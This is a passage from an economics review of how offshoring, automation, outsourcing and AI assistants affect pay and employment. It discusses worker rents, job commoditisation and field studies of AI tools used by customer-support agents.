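A firm might open an Indian centre because it already needs a different mix of staff, so Tambe and Hitt looked for reasons to offshore that were unrelated to that mix. They used whether the firm already had other staff abroad, who could share the cost of an office, and how many of its IT workers had security clearances, since secret work has to stay in the country. Estimates based on these differences were, if anything, larger. The clearance measure is open to objection, because firms that do secret work may need unusual IT staff anyway. The comparison between countries is more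 persuasive. The shift was associated with having IT staff in India but not elsewhere abroad, so it was not a general effect of companies becoming more global.

Tambe and Hitt measured proportions rather than totals, so a firm whose American IT department doubled could show the same 8-point fall as one that dismissed programmers. Some of those programmers may also have moved to firms without an Indian centre, which would make the national effect smaller than the gap between the two kinds of firm. The study found no significant effect among IT and other business services firms, perhaps because these firms need technical staff close to their clients. It did not measure changes in the pay of the programmers who stayed.

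### Whose pay rose and whose fell

The best-known evidence on pay comes from Denmark. In *The Wage Effects of Offshoring*, Hummels, Jørgensen and colleagues (2014) linked records of the country's whole workforce to its private-sector firms and their imports. They compared each worker's wages before and after the same employer began to import more. Offshoring raised the wages of high-skilled workers and lowered those of low-skilled workers. This comparison left out people who lost their jobs, but a 2011 version of the paper tracked them. Workers displaced from offshoring firms lost more earnings than other displaced workers, and low-skilled workers recovered most slowly.

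But the study mainly concerns manufacturing. A factory that buys parts abroad replaces machine operators and keeps its engineers, whereas a bank that buys software abroad may replace its engineers. De Lyon (2022) argues that results for goods may not hold for services because producing services takes more skill. De Lyon found that growth in service imports in British local labour markets was associated with a relative fall in wages in the top half of the pay distribution.

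Other British studies have found different effects. Geishecker and Görg, in *Services offshoring and wages*, found that service offshoring lowered the real wages of low- and medium-skilled workers, while skilled workers may have gained. Magli, in *The Spillover Effect of Services Offshoring on Local Labour Markets*, found that it raised average wages and employment in the areas where the offshoring firms were located, because other local firms benefited too. Magli's and De Lyon's main results could both be right, since average pay can rise while the top half falls behind the rest. But in an earlier version of Magli's paper, managers and professionals gained most, which is hard to reconcile with De Lyon's findings. It is still unclear how service offshoring affects skilled workers' relative pay.

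American data show that offshoring can accompany both wider and narrower pay gaps, at different points of the pay scale. Oldenski, in *Offshoring and the polarization of the US labor market*, studied offshoring by US firms from 2002 to 2008. In industries that offshored more, median earners fell further behind those at the 75th percentile and lost some of their lead over those at the 25th.

*Offshoring and wage inequality* (Criscuolo and Garicano, 2010) uses occupational licensing to study the effects of offshoring. Someone in another country usually cannot do a job that requires a British licence, however cheap communication becomes, so researchers can see what happens to jobs that are very hard to offshore as imports grow. According to Liu and Trefler, both pay and employment rose in licensed occupations. This fits the idea that cheap foreign support makes workers whose jobs stay at home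 more valuable. The rise in employment matters because licences limit the number of new entrants, so a rise in pay alone might have meant only that too few people were qualified.

### Why so many offshorable jobs stayed

The Indian technology industry and the Philippine IT and business-process industry together now employ about 7.8 million people, who serve customers all over the world, including in their own countries. Even if every one of them had replaced an American, the total would be only about a quarter of Blinder's lower figure. This total leaves out other countries that receive offshored work, but assuming one-for-one replacement is also an overestimate, because a task often takes more hours abroad than at home.

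Part of the difference arises because Blinder scored jobs on whether someone could do them from abroad, and never forecast that all such jobs would move abroad. A job can score 80 and still cost more to do abroad once the firm has paid for coordination.

Tambe and Hitt found that most of the offshoring up to 2006 was in jobs that scored above 92 on Blinder's index of offshorability, although Blinder regarded any occupation above 75 as highly offshorable in the long run. Firms had mostly moved the easiest work, as one would expect if coordination costs were holding back the rest.

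Rising wages abroad can sharply reduce the share of work worth offshoring. In the previous section's invented example, local staff cost $80, foreign staff cost $20, and coordination factors run evenly from 2 to 6, so the firm sends half its tasks abroad. If the foreign wage rises to $30, the break-even factor falls from 4 to about 2.7, and only a sixth of the tasks are still worth sending. Offshoring can itself push up foreign wages when many companies hire in the same few cities.

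Staff turnover also raises the cost of each productive hour. Suppose a new employee in Manila needs three months of paid training. If she stays for three years, each productive hour costs about 9% more than her wage. If she leaves after one year, each productive hour costs a third more than her wage, and someone at head office has to explain the work to her replacement.

Offshoring is also harder to see when demand is growing. If a firm with 100 programmers in Ohio needs 50 more and hires them in India, a third of its programmers are now offshore, but nobody in Ohio has lost a job. The people affected are those who would otherwise have filled the 50 new posts, and they are hard to find in any survey.

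None of the studies in this section measured how much each cause contributed. The evidence is strongest for coordination costs. The arithmetic shows only that the effects of the other three could have been large.

Blinder's scores were more useful for ranking jobs than for counting how many would be lost to offshoring. Studies by Crinò and by Tambe and Hitt both found that the kinds of jobs he rated easy to offshore did worse than others.

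### Telling offshoring from automation

Those jobs might have declined even without offshoring. Offshoring and automation both suit work with clear rules, and falling computing costs helped both spread in the same years. Routine work was one of Crinò's criteria for counting an occupation as tradeable, so the study could attribute a payroll clerk's job loss to offshoring when software was the cause. Liu and Trefler tried to account for technology by controlling for investment in computers and software. This may remove part of offshoring's own effect, because firms also need computers and networks to offshore.

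To separate the two, researchers need occupations that are exposed to one and not the other. The growth rates in this table are invented.

| Yearly change in employment | Hard to offshore | Easy to offshore |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Bank tellers: −2% | Payroll clerks: −3% |
| **Not routine** | Sales managers: +2% | Programmers: +1% |

Routine jobs grow 4 percentage points more slowly than other jobs within each column, and jobs that are easy to offshore grow 1 point more slowly than the rest within each row. Comparing only payroll clerks and sales managers would show a 5-point gap, but not how much of it came from offshoring.

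In *Explaining job polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) studied 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. Over this period, employment grew in high-paid and low-paid occupations relative to those in the middle, a pattern called job polarisation. The researchers rated occupations by how routine the work is and how easy it is to offshore, and estimated how much each mattered. They also allowed for an indirect effect in which, for example, a bank that saves money on clerks can charge less, attract more customers and so need more staff of every kind.

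Their model accounts for much of the polarisation, both within industries and through the growth of some industries at the expense of others. A 2011 version reports that technology that replaces routine work was the most important cause, and that offshoring contributed. Growth in demand for the cheaper products reduced the effect of both. Differences in how countries set wages explained little.

This is good evidence that automation mattered more than offshoring for European employment as a whole, but it includes factory work and does not separate out software or back-office jobs. The ratings also describe what could happen to a job, not what a firm did with it. If a bank moved its payroll work to Manila in 2001 and automated it there in 2008, European data would show only that the jobs had gone. The previous section gave reasons to expect this sequence, and when it happens there is no correct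 way to divide the job losses between offshoring and automation.

### What the record suggests about AI

Like Blinder's scores, measures of AI exposure leave out the cost of setting up, explaining and checking the work, so they will probably be better at predicting which occupations suffer most than how many jobs disappear. The offshoring studies also suggest looking beyond average pay, because an average fall of 1% went with a fall of 15% for people who moved down. Research that tracks only workers who keep their jobs would miss this loss. Contract staff are again likely to be among the first affected where they do the most self-contained work.

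There is less reason to expect skilled workers to gain again from AI. In Crinò's estimates, they gained because firms moved other people's tasks abroad and kept theirs at home. But AI can also do tasks that used to take years of experience, such as finding a fault in a large program or a risky clause in a contract. De Lyon's results may be a better guide than those from Danish factories, because skilled people in Britain competed with skilled people abroad. Still, a senior lawyer whose AI does the research may win more clients, so the productivity effect could still outweigh the loss of tasks to AI.

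Working close to the client will also protect jobs less than it did against offshoring, since a firm can use AI for the rest of an adviser's work without splitting the job between two places. Licensing rules may still require a qualified accountant to sign the accounts, but they don't protect the juniors who prepare them.

Some of what slowed offshoring has no close equivalent in AI. When thousands of companies hire in Bangalore, wages there rise and trained staff leave for better offers. A company that has taught an AI system its procedures does not lose that training when a competitor starts using the same model. AI has its own limits, since computing power can become scarce and expensive and people still have to check the output, but these limits may loosen much faster. The best result on the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects described earlier, rose from 2.5% to 41.3%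 in about a year, whereas Liu and Trefler's estimates cover ten years of rising imports. If AI put as many people out of their occupations in two years as imports did in ten, far more of them would be looking for new work at the same time, and their losses could well exceed 15%.

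## Why firms target jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere

Part of the local wage of $80 an hour used in the cost comparisons so far may be worker rent, the extra pay a worker would lose by moving to the next best job. A firm has a stronger reason to replace a worker who earns rent, and doing so can leave society poorer even when it saves the firm money.

Workers can bargain for rents because a firm has to spend money to fill a job. A law firm that has recruited and trained an associate would have to spend the same again to replace her, so she can hold out for higher pay. A union can hold out on behalf of a whole workforce. Pay norms can also create rents, because staff compare their pay with that of colleagues. A bank that pays its traders well may find it awkward to pay its clerks the least they would accept. Licences raise pay by limiting who may do a job. Some firms also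 pay more than they must to motivate staff or stop them leaving, which economists call paying an efficiency wage.

Some high pay is not rent. A programmer with a scarce skill could earn the same at another firm, and a support agent's extra pay for night shifts compensates for the hours.

### Why a high-rent job goes first

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add rents to a model of automation. They divide workers into groups by characteristics such as age and education, and in the basic version everyone in a group is equally good at any given task. The pay for task x is

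pay = w × μ(x)

Here w is the base wage, which anyone in the group can get, and μ(x) measures the rent attached to the task as a multiple of that wage. It equals 1 in a job with no rent and 1.25 in a job that pays 25% above the base wage. More people want the high-rent jobs than firms will hire. A firm automates a task if a machine can do it for less than the worker costs, including the rent.

Suppose there are ten equally able office workers. Five earn the base wage of $40,000, and the others earn $45,000, $50,000, $55,000, $60,000 and $65,000. A new AI system could do any of their jobs except the best-paid one for $46,000 a year. Firms will use it to replace the people earning $50,000, $55,000 and $60,000. It could do the lower-paid jobs just as well, but it would cost more than the workers who do them now.

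High-rent tasks pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that firms target these tasks whenever a new technology suits high-rent and low-rent tasks equally within each group of workers. If a technology worked mainly on low-rent tasks, firms might automate those first.

The three displaced workers now compete for ordinary jobs, which lowers the base wage by, say, 5%. Since rents are a fixed percentage of the base wage, pay in the remaining high-rent jobs also falls by 5%. The table compares pay at each rank in the group, regardless of who holds it.

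| Rank in the group | Pay before | Pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest five | $40,000 | $38,000 | −5% |
| 6th | $45,000 | $38,000 | −16% |
| 7th | $50,000 | $38,000 | −24% |
| 8th | $55,000 | $38,000 | −31% |
| 9th | $60,000 | $42,750 | −29% |
| Highest | $65,000 | $61,750 | −5% |

These pay changes form a U on a graph. Pay falls most in the upper part of the group, but the workers at the very top avoid this fall because AI cannot do their jobs. This compresses wages within the group, while the group as a whole falls behind workers whose jobs AI cannot do.

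### How a firm can gain when society loses

When the firm replaces the worker on $50,000 with AI that costs $46,000, it saves $4,000 a year. She moves to a job at about $40,000 and loses $10,000. Together they are $6,000 worse off, because the AI costs more than the roughly $40,000 of output she adds in her next job. If the AI cost $30,000, replacing her would leave society $10,000 better off, although she would still lose $10,000.

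Eliminating overpaid jobs can be wasteful because these jobs already have too few workers, and automation moves more people out of them. A firm that has to pay $50,000 hires only as long as each extra person adds at least that much, so it hires fewer people than it would at $40,000. This argument applies only when the extra pay is a rent. If the extra $10,000 had compensated the worker for night shifts, she would be no worse off in an ordinary day job, and the firm's $4,000 gain would be a gain for society as well.

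### Estimates for the United States, 1980–2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. For each of 49 industries, they estimated how much robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced workers' share of income. They then assigned the lost work to groups according to who had done each industry's routine jobs in 1980. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks.

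If one group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its average pay fell by about 20% relative to the other's. Within groups, the losses followed the predicted U shape. In the simplest comparison, losing those 10 points was associated with a pay drop of about 16% in the lower part of a group's pay range and at the 99th percentile, and 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles.

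To measure the lost rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo treated pay at a group's 30th percentile as its base wage. After adjusting for other influences, such as education and the decline of manufacturing, they found that a 10-point increase in automation lowered the base wage by 15.3% and average pay by a further 3.7%. They interpret this further drop, about a fifth of the total, as lost rent. It implies that the automated jobs had paid about 37% more than the group's average job.

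They also checked whether people had left high-rent jobs. They identified these jobs by how much more they paid than other jobs, how much people's pay fell after losing them, and how seldom people quit. Quit rates are useful evidence because people hold on to a job that overpays them, but have less reason to stay in one whose extra pay only makes up for bad conditions. On these measures, the premium in automated jobs was between 19% and 45%, with a central estimate of 35%.

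Displaced workers compete with other groups for jobs, which spreads more than half of the fall in base wages to those groups, but lost rents do not spread this way. Automation explains 52% of the rise in pay inequality between groups since 1980. Lower demand for the affected workers accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and lost rents for the other 10.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that the inefficient loss of rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gain from automation. A simple calculation gives almost the same range. Suppose a worker could earn $40,000 elsewhere, and automation saves the firm 30% of what the job costs.

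| Rent premium | Worker's pay | Firm saves | Worker loses | Loss as share of saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $48,000 | $14,400 | $8,000 | 56% |
| 35% | $54,000 | $16,200 | $14,000 | 86% |
| 50% | $60,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 | 111% |

In the full model, cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the whole period. Workers also lost rents, the pay above what they could earn elsewhere, which reduced the net gain to 1.3% if that premium was 20%, or 0.3% if it was 35%. With a 50% premium, automation would have made the economy less productive.

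These results depend heavily on the assumed 30% saving. That figure comes from research on industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to every industry because they had no data on other technologies. If the true saving was 60%, lost rents offset only about half as much of the gain. The U-shaped pattern does not depend on this assumption in the same way, so the evidence that automation removed rents is stronger than the estimate of how much this harmed society.

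The evidence is also weaker for graduates, who do much of today's knowledge work. Their estimated rent loss was about as large as other workers', but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Depending on the measure, 60% to 80% of all the rent loss happened in the 1980s, long before the AI models that firms have adopted since 2023.

### Outsourcing removes rents without a machine

A firm can also stop paying a rent by moving the worker to another employer. In 2005 the carmaker Daimler moved several of its German staff canteens into a separate company. Most of the workers kept doing the same work in the same place, but for a new employer.

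In *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (2016, published 2017), Goldschmidt and Schmieder found about 1,000 cases of outsourcing in Germany's social security records for 1975 to 2009. They looked for groups of at least ten people who left a large workplace together and appeared the next year at a catering, cleaning, security or logistics company. The old workplace had to stay open, and it typically did not refill the jobs. They compared each outsourced worker with a similar worker in the same occupation and industry whose job had stayed in-house.

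Before outsourcing, pay in the two groups moved together. Afterwards, the outsourced workers' pay dipped slightly and then stayed flat, while the other group's pay kept rising. The gap was about 10% within three years and was still there after ten. The outsourced workers worked as many days a year as before.

Outsourced workers' pay seems to have fallen because they lost rent, the part of their pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Goldschmidt and Schmieder followed people who changed jobs to estimate how much more each workplace paid than others would pay the same person. This premium fell by about 10% when workers were outsourced, enough to explain the whole loss in pay. Employers with high premiums were more likely to outsource, and their workers lost more. Pay norms probably help to explain this. A workplace that paid its other staff 10% above the market also paid its cleaners, guards,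 and catering and logistics workers about 8% above it.

Dube and Kaplan (2010), in *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?*, found similar effects in the United States. Outsourced janitors earned 4% to 7% less than those employed in-house, and outsourced guards earned 8% to 24% less. Differences in skill did not explain the gap. They also found that the loss of rents was greatest in the upper half of each occupation's pay range, as in the American automation data.

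Contractors can also save money by using less labor. *Cutting Hours Through Outsourcing*, a 2026 working paper from the World Inequality Lab, describes subcontractors that compete for contracts by cutting hours and jobs at the client's site, so the remaining staff work harder and quality falls. The German records cover days of work but not hours, so part of the 10% could in principle reflect shorter days, although the outsourced workers were no more likely to go part-time.

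The German workers were already low-paid, so losing their wage premiums increased national wage inequality. Goldschmidt and Schmieder attribute about 9% of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s to the outsourcing of cleaning, security and logistics. They warn that the effects may differ for other kinds of work. Business service firms also came to employ a larger share of German accountants and IT staff, but Goldschmidt and Schmieder did not estimate how this affected pay.

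### What this suggests about offshoring

The same reasoning should apply to offshoring, because a supplier in Manila is at least as free of the client's pay norms and union agreements as a catering company in Stuttgart. This is an inference, since Acemoglu and Restrepo leave outsourcing and trade to future research, and the German and American outsourcing studies cover only work that stayed in the country.

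Suppose two equally good accountants in Chicago could each earn $60 an hour at most firms. One works for a firm that pays $60, and the other works for a bank that pays $80. Accountants abroad cost $20 an hour but take 3.5 times as long, so replacing an hour of Chicago work costs $70. The bank offshores the job, while the other firm keeps its accountant. The bank saves $10 an hour, but its accountant loses $20 by moving to a $60 job, so together they are $10 an hour worse off.

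Foreign workers who take over the work, unlike AI, may earn rents of their own. If the foreign accountants could earn only $12 an hour elsewhere, they gain $8 an hour for 3.5 hours, or $28. This exceeds the loss to the United States, so the world is $18 better off. A global capability centre that pays well by local standards would therefore move part of the rent abroad and eliminate the rest.

Some older evidence suggests that trade removes rents. Borjas and Ramey, cited by Acemoglu and Restrepo, attribute 15% to 33% of trade's effect on American graduates' pay advantage between 1976 and 1990 to the loss of high-rent jobs. But firms cannot always move the jobs with the highest rents, because some of those rents come from licences that also keep the work in the client's country.

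### How a threat can lower pay while the job stays

In the AI example, the worker on $50,000 would rather take a pay cut to $43,000 than lose her job and earn $40,000 elsewhere. The firm would rather pay her $43,000 than spend $46,000 on AI. If they can renegotiate, she keeps the job at $7,000 less and the firm doesn't buy the system. Society loses nothing, because the money moves from her to the firm.

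The economist Dani Rodrik described this effect for trade in *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997). He argued that when firms can more easily replace workers with people abroad, workers lose bargaining power and accept lower pay and benefits wherever these are negotiated. They also bear more of the cost of better working conditions, and their pay and hours become less stable. Rodrik counted most middle managers among the people at risk, but thought many professionals were mobile enough to benefit. That may be less true today, since a professional who can move to another country still competes with AI there.

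A threat works only if the firm would gain by carrying it out. The worker earning $50,000 could ignore the threat if AI cost $52,000 a year, or if it were cheap to run but so expensive to set up that the firm would never recover the cost. When AI gets cheaper, some threats that were empty become credible, and pay could fall even in firms that have not automated anything. AI can also make workers more interchangeable, which reduces what they could earn elsewhere and could lower their pay further.

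The threat of moving work elsewhere can lower pay even when no job moves, which makes the effect hard to measure. Goldschmidt and Schmieder describe the case of Harvard University, where in-house service staff had to compete with outside contractors. A university committee reported in 2001 that this competition had put pressure on the unions to accept pay at the contractors' level. Goldschmidt and Schmieder also think that German firms won concessions from unions partly by threatening to move production to Eastern Europe.

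Acemoglu and Restrepo mostly leave out the effect of threats on pay in the jobs that remain, because they treat the rent in each job as fixed. They acknowledge that firms would not automate wastefully if workers and firms bargained efficiently over both pay and jobs. Their data allow a partial test of the threat effect. If threats had cut many people's pay in the remaining jobs, total rent losses would be larger than the losses from people leaving high-rent jobs. The two estimates are similar, which suggests that most of the loss came from people leaving, but the range of 19% to 45% is so wide that a modest threat effect can't be ruled out.

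### When the extra pay buys effort

A manager might object that high pay is worth the money because it makes people work harder or stay longer. Acemoglu and Restrepo include a simple version of this idea. A worker can neglect her job and earn money on the side, equal to a share e of the base wage. The firm catches her with probability P, and she then has to take a job at the base wage. To make honest work worthwhile, the firm must pay

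pay = w × (1 + e × (1 − P) / P)

If a worker's base wage is $40,000, she could make 20% of that on the side, and the firm would catch her 40% of the time, the firm has to pay $52,000 to motivate her. AI that needs no such incentive would save the firm the extra $12,000. But the worker receives that money, so society does not gain when the firm stops paying it. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore treat this premium like any other rent. They assume that no other contract would motivate her more cheaply.

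Their answer works well when AI replaces the worker, but less well when another person does. A supplier in Manila that pays no premium may get careless work, or lose its staff as soon as it has trained them. The client would then save less than the full $12,000. So where firms pay a premium to get effort or loyalty, AI substitution has an advantage over offshoring, unless the person checking the AI's work must also be paid a premium.

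The formula also implies that a firm could cut the premium without replacing anyone. If monitoring software raised the chance of catching a careless worker from 40% to 80%, the firm would need to pay only $42,000 to deter carelessness.

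## How AI makes cheaper workers closer substitutes for expensive ones

Closer monitoring is not the only way to lower pay without replacing anyone. A firm can also redesign a job so that the result depends less on who does it, which is commoditisation of labour. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, built a formal model of it. In their model a job consists of many tasks, and a person does all of them. For some tasks the result depends on the worker's know-how, as when a barista makes coffee by hand. The firm has standardised the others, so that anyone who presses the button on the espresso machine gets the same coffee. The output of the job is

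output = z^s × ω^(1−s)

Here s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardised, z is the quality of its technology, and ω is how well the worker suits the job. If s is 0.2, a worker who suits the job twice as well produces 2^0.8 times as much, or 74% more. If s is 0.8, that worker produces 2^0.2 times as much, or 15% more.

Here, "good" refers only to a worker's fit with one particular job, which ω measures. Fukui and colleagues assume that all workers are alike until they meet an employer. Using the formula to compare a senior employee with a junior one therefore extends their model, though the arithmetic is the same.

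### Why firms become less choosy and pay less

When a firm with an empty post meets a candidate, it learns how well she fits and then either hires her or waits for someone better. The firm loses output while it waits, which may be worthwhile if a better candidate would add 74%, but probably not if she would add 15%. Standardising narrows the gap between candidates, so a firm that does it becomes less selective and fills its posts faster.

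A firm can also pay less when a post is easy to fill. In an invented example, a worker produces $100 an hour. If she and the firm fail to agree, she can expect the equivalent of $20 an hour from looking for other work, and the firm can expect $20 an hour from waiting for another candidate. An agreement therefore creates an extra $60 an hour. If they split it equally, as in Fukui and colleagues' calibration, she earns $50, which is her $20 plus $30. Suppose standardisation then raises her output to $110, but also makes replacements so easy to find that the firm can expect $45 an hour from waiting. Only $45 is left to split, so she earns $42.50, which is 15% less than before, even though she produces 10% more.

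In a perfectly competitive labour market, firms would gain no bargaining power from standardising jobs, because they could already replace any worker at once at the going wage, and a worker who was offered less would go elsewhere. The model's result depends on hiring taking time, and on posts being costly to create and surviving when someone leaves. A coffee chain, for example, has already paid for its shop, so it still has a job to fill when a barista quits. In *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"* (2026), the economist Seula Kim stresses how much depends on posts surviving. When Fukui and colleagues let the value of an empty post fall to zero, standardisation lowers output per worker and raises workers' share of that output.

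Standardising helps a firm only if its technology is better than the know-how of the people it hires, so in the model the firms with the best technology do most of the standardising. These also tend to be the largest firms. If all firms were identical and standardised equally, workers would find new jobs as easily as firms found new workers. An employee at McDonald's could threaten to leave for Burger King, and workers as a whole would keep the same share of output.

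That exception may matter for AI, because competing firms can rent the same models. If every bank buys the same assistant, bank analysts may become interchangeable without losing bargaining power, since each could quickly be useful at another bank. Firms would still differ in how well they connect the AI to their own records and procedures, and those that do it best could probably pay less. This is an inference from Fukui and colleagues' model, as they do not discuss AI in the main text.

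In this model of commoditisation, people still do every task, and the firms that standardise end up employing more people. Jobs become easier to find but pay less. Under automation, a machine takes over a task and leaves less for people to do. Commoditisation also differs from Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of rents, in which a firm removes the extra pay by eliminating the job. Many AI tools probably both automate and commoditise work. A tool that drafts an agent's replies, for example, automates the typing and lets a newcomer give the answer a veteran would have given.

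### How well the model fits American firms

Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to the sizes of American firms in 1980 and to pay by firm size in the early 1980s, when large firms paid far more than small ones. They started every firm at an arbitrary s of 0.5, then let firms pay to raise it. They set the cost of raising s so that the share of national employment at firms with at least 10,000 employees rose by 4.3 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2023.

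In the model, those firms raise s to about 0.63. A worker who is twice as good then adds 29% rather than 41%. Output per worker in these firms rises by more than 25%, pay falls by about 8%, and the cost of hiring someone falls by nearly 40%. The firms' pay advantage over the smallest firms drops from more than 50% to about 30%. In the data, it dropped further, from almost 60% to about 20%.

Economists have often attributed the growth of very large firms to rising productivity. In this model, rising productivity alone would have increased these firms' pay advantage, because they would have had to pay more to attract extra staff. Standardisation can explain why their pay advantage shrank as they grew. Surveys by an American association of personnel managers also fit the model. In them, the typical firm with more than 5,000 employees spent only about a third as much per hire as the typical firm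 with fewer than 100, though the sample was not representative.

The evidence doesn't include a direct measure of standardisation. Kim suggests that better working conditions or closer monitoring might also explain why large firms can now pay less. The model was also built for services such as retail, where warehouse workers can follow a handheld device's instructions on what to fetch. Fukui and colleagues' closest example to knowledge work is a support agent who reads scripted answers instead of learning the product. The 8% fall therefore can't be used to predict what will happen to programmers' pay.

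### An early AI assistant in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI assistance at work, also covers support agents. The 5,172 agents in the study answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States, but 89% of the agents worked elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines. Some worked for the company and others for outsourcing suppliers.

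The AI tool read each chat, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore its suggestions. The tool's developer had trained it on past chats and marked those by the company's top performers, so that it would learn habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question before offering a diagnosis.

Most of the rollout took place in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two trainers were available. Managers spread the members of each team over different sessions so that customers would not have to wait, which meant that teammates got the tool at different times. On average, 5% of a team had it in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021. Apart from a small pilot, nobody assigned the tool at random, and the agents who received it were already faster than those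 who never did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the change in each agent's performance after getting the tool with the change among agents who did not yet have it.

Agents with the AI tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less experienced and less skilled agents, but the most experienced agents hardly sped up, and the most skilled gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

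Suppose a newcomer used to solve two problems an hour and a veteran 2.6. The company could pay the veteran up to 30% more per hour without raising its cost per problem. If the tool lifts the newcomer to 2.6 and doesn't change the veteran's rate, that reason for paying her more is gone. Replacing her also costs less, because a new hire becomes useful sooner. This is the same bargaining effect as in Fukui and colleagues' model.

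The study had no data on wages or hiring, so we don't know whether veterans' pay fell. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting performance targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, so newcomers may have earned more, at least until the company raised the targets. Veterans' past chats had also helped train the tool, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should be paid for such data.

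Part of the gain came from learning. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they got it. Newer agents also became less likely to quit, although Kim suggests that making workers easier to replace might raise turnover.

### Who gains from newer tools

The tool in that study predates ChatGPT. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen support agents and withheld it from another 3,045. Agents in both groups had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it.

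Agents with access to the AI suggestions identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customers gave slightly better ratings and were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. One reason for the small effects is that agents used the suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats. Using them had about four times the effect of having access to them. Another reason may be that the work was already highly standardised. A chatbot dealt with customers first, and agents had a searchable library of approved replies.

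As in the earlier study, the weakest agents gained most. The best fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back for help. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once, since those who used it left each customer waiting longer. The "best" agents were still fairly new, and they may also have had different cases, because Alibaba's system assigned customers partly by agents' past performance. The gap between strong and weak agents narrowed partly because the strong ones got worse, and that is a poor reason for a firm to prefer cheaper staff.

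Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite experiments from 2023 on writing, programming, law exams and management consulting in which weaker performers gained most from AI. Ni and colleagues, however, mention other research suggesting that experienced workers may benefit more where AI adds to what they already know. Evidence of falling junior hiring, covered in a later section, also suggests that AI may favor experienced workers.

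All these field results concern tools that suggest text to a person, but newer AI agents can complete many freelance projects by themselves. If AI can handle a whole chat, a company may need neither the newcomer nor the veteran. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that firms might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by developing AI that works without them.

### Removing simple tasks can raise pay

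AI can also make a job harder to enter. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it removes. They assume that people who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that remain in it. Under these assumptions, automating the simple tasks excludes people who can do only those, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If the difficult tasks are automated instead, more people qualify and pay falls.

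Their main example is two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the calculations and checks that had been the expert part of their job, and kept the counting and stocking.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
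| Accounting clerks: jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Inventory clerks: jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. A measure of AI exposure based only on the share of routine tasks would not have shown the difference between the two.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had been added or removed. They rated the expertise of each task by its wording, on the theory that descriptions of expert work use uncommon, field-specific words. When the expertise an occupation required rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by about 1.8% relative to other occupations and its employment fell by about 5%.

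This pattern is consistent but weak, since changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth. It is also unclear how much any individual's pay changed, because average pay in an occupation falls when less expert people join it, even if nobody already there takes a pay cut. The expertise measure works badly for managers, whose job descriptions get low scores because they use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Some of the accounting clerks' jobs may also have moved abroad, since bookkeeping is easy to offshore.

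In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the same argument to AI. They expect it to open some occupations to more people while making elite ones harder to enter. The effect on lawyers depends largely on whether AI searches old cases or judges which ones will persuade a court. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the tool supplied much of the expertise, since working out what was wrong took up much of each chat. Autor and Thompson's theory would predict that such a tool narrows the gap between agents, as happened in the study.

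Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology "expertise-leveling" if it lets less expert workers do tasks that used to require someone else's expertise. One example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through a fingertip. Before it existed, one person drew blood, another analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. Now a medical technician can take the reading alone. The technician becomes more valuable, and the specialists become less scarce unless they can spend the time saved on harder cases.

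Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect on a larger scale. They removed the need to know a city's streets, and in many places the need for a taxi licence. This made it easier for new drivers to enter the trade, but exposed existing drivers to more competition. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their pay fell relative to the average.

### Why skill may matter more when AI does the work

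Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will usually be more effective as a collaborator for experts than as a replacement. In their view, a tool that works alone must be almost flawless, but one that advises an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes. One of their examples is an assistant that Schneider Electric built for engineers and electricians. It summarises sensor data, drafts maintenance reports and translates them for clients, and it reportedly halved the time engineers spend on a report. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for these workers, but they have no wage data.

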